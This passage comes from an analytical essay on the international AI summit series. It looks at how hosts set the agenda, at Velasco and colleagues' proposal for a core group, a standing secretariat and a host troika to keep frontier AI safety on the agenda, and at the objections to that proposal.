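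The Barbados meeting helps a little with the last of these problems, because it was larger and more varied and still put safety high on its agenda. But the hosts issued its call in their own names, so the meeting does not show that a large group of governments would have agreed to the call.

The record most strongly supports two of these explanations. Hosts were free to set the agenda, which allowed every change, and belief in severe risk best explains why safety returned in 2026. The change of American government probably affected the New Delhi wording, but it cannot account for the earlier shift. The hosts' economic interests cannot be separated from their views on risk, because both gave France and India reasons to prefer the agendas they chose. A French official who wanted investment had an incentive to see warnings about frontier AI as exaggerated, and may also have sincerely believed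 that they were.

### Proposals to limit the host's discretion

An agreement cannot make governments believe in a risk, but it could limit future hosts' freedom to set the agenda. Velasco and colleagues proposed rules to do this shortly before the Paris summit. Their central recommendation was to keep the most advanced AI as the core subject of the series, whatever else a host added.

| Element | Practice so far | Proposal |
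|---|---|---|
| Hosting | A government volunteers | Regions take turns, and leading AI countries in each region bid two years ahead |
| Secretariat | The host's own staff | A small team that stays from one summit to the next, alongside the host's staff |
| Participants | The host's guest list | A core group for advanced AI, and a wider group for uses in the public interest |
| Agenda | The host decides | The core group sets the agenda on advanced AI, and the host sets the rest |
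| Frequency | Irregular | A summit every year, with technical and ministerial meetings in between |

The core group would consist of countries chosen by criteria such as their AI industry, experts and regulations. Velasco and colleagues suggested the European Union and 15 countries, including China, India, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The leading companies could attend as observers. The previous, present and next hosts would also work together as a "troika" on a multi-year plan. This idea came partly from the EU, where three successive presidencies of the Council share an 18-month programme.

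The secretariat might have made the most practical difference. Ministers in Seoul planned to propose thresholds for severe risk, but nobody was responsible for reminding them to do it. A permanent team of even five people could have asked each government for its proposals, circulated them and told the French organisers what was missing. Velasco and colleagues preferred a small team to a full international organisation, which would need more money and negotiation. They also pointed out that the host institution matters, because China, for example, does not belong to the OECD and might not trust a secretariat there.

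Meetings between summits would have been useful in 2026. The first two summits were less than seven months apart, but there will be 16 months between New Delhi and Geneva. The attack on Hugging Face came five months into that gap, so governments that wanted to respond had to find another place to meet. If an interim meeting had been scheduled for the autumn, they could have discussed the attack within the series, with China and India present.

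The troika looks less promising. For the Paris summit, it would have included South Korea, France and India, all of which wanted a wider agenda. For New Delhi, it would have been France, India and Switzerland. Consulting other hosts keeps safety on the agenda only if some of them want it there. Velasco and colleagues would also have left each host with "final authority" over its summit's results, so France could have accepted an agenda item on frontier AI and still produced a statement that did not mention it.

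Under the proposed hosting rules, only members of the core group could bid. Switzerland is not among the suggested members, so it might not have been allowed to host the 2027 summit. Yet Velasco and colleagues also wanted neutral venues so that the major AI powers would come, and Switzerland is an obvious choice by that standard. They did say that the membership criteria would need regular review.

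### Objections to a fixed safety core

One objection that Velasco and colleagues discussed is that a series devoted to advanced AI would seem preoccupied with what might go wrong. They proposed a second track on benefits, open to more countries, but this would meet the objection only if ministers took that track seriously. Velasco and colleagues recommended concentrating political effort, including any declaration, on the first track, so a government outside the core group might reasonably conclude that it had been invited to the less important meeting.

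The objection about exclusion is that none of the suggested core members is in Africa or Latin America. Velasco and colleagues replied that poorer countries already have a voice on wider AI issues in global institutions, and that a smaller group can reach agreement more easily. The second point is plausible, but the first does not fully answer the objection. A model that helps someone start an epidemic would endanger Kenya as much as Germany, but access to other forums does not give Kenya a say on the risks the core group would discuss. Kenya was also a founding member of the network of safety institutes, which suggests it has something to contribute.

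Another objection is that separating advanced AI from the rest creates an artificial division. A safeguard that fails in Swahili, for example, concerns both language access and severe risk, and it is unclear which track should deal with it. Velasco and colleagues accepted that such divisions could arise, but thought advanced AI posed challenges distinctive enough to justify its own track. They also had a good practical reason to want a boundary, warning in January 2025 that a very broad agenda could entangle the series in disputes such as those over the regulation of social media. A few weeks later, JD Vance used his speech in Paris to attack the EU's law on online platforms.

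With fixed rules, the series might also lose political support, because a host that has to carry out somebody else's programme may send a junior minister. Velasco and colleagues considered continued political will more important than any particular structure. A summit without leaders would achieve little, however good its rules, but Paris and New Delhi suggest that leaders can also attend in large numbers without doing much about severe risk.

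The people who wrote the memo had their own interests in the question. Some worked for organisations that campaign or do research on AI risk, and two worked at Google DeepMind, which as a leading laboratory could have become an observer in the core group. The memo states that they do not all agree with every recommendation.

The proposal's hardest problem, which has become clearer since it was written, is that a core group would need American cooperation, because most of the leading developers are American. If the rules had existed in 2024, when Biden's government supported the safety institutes and the plan for thresholds, the core group might well have stopped France from dropping those subjects. But by February 2026 the United States was arguing against a focus on "speculative risks", and in a group that worked by consensus it could have blocked those subjects.

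The Paris Call is closer to the separate talks on severe risks, among fewer countries, that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had suggested. Its signatories could write about loss of control because they did not need American or Chinese consent. But as BetaKit noted, it is unclear how much their promises can achieve without the two countries that lead AI development.
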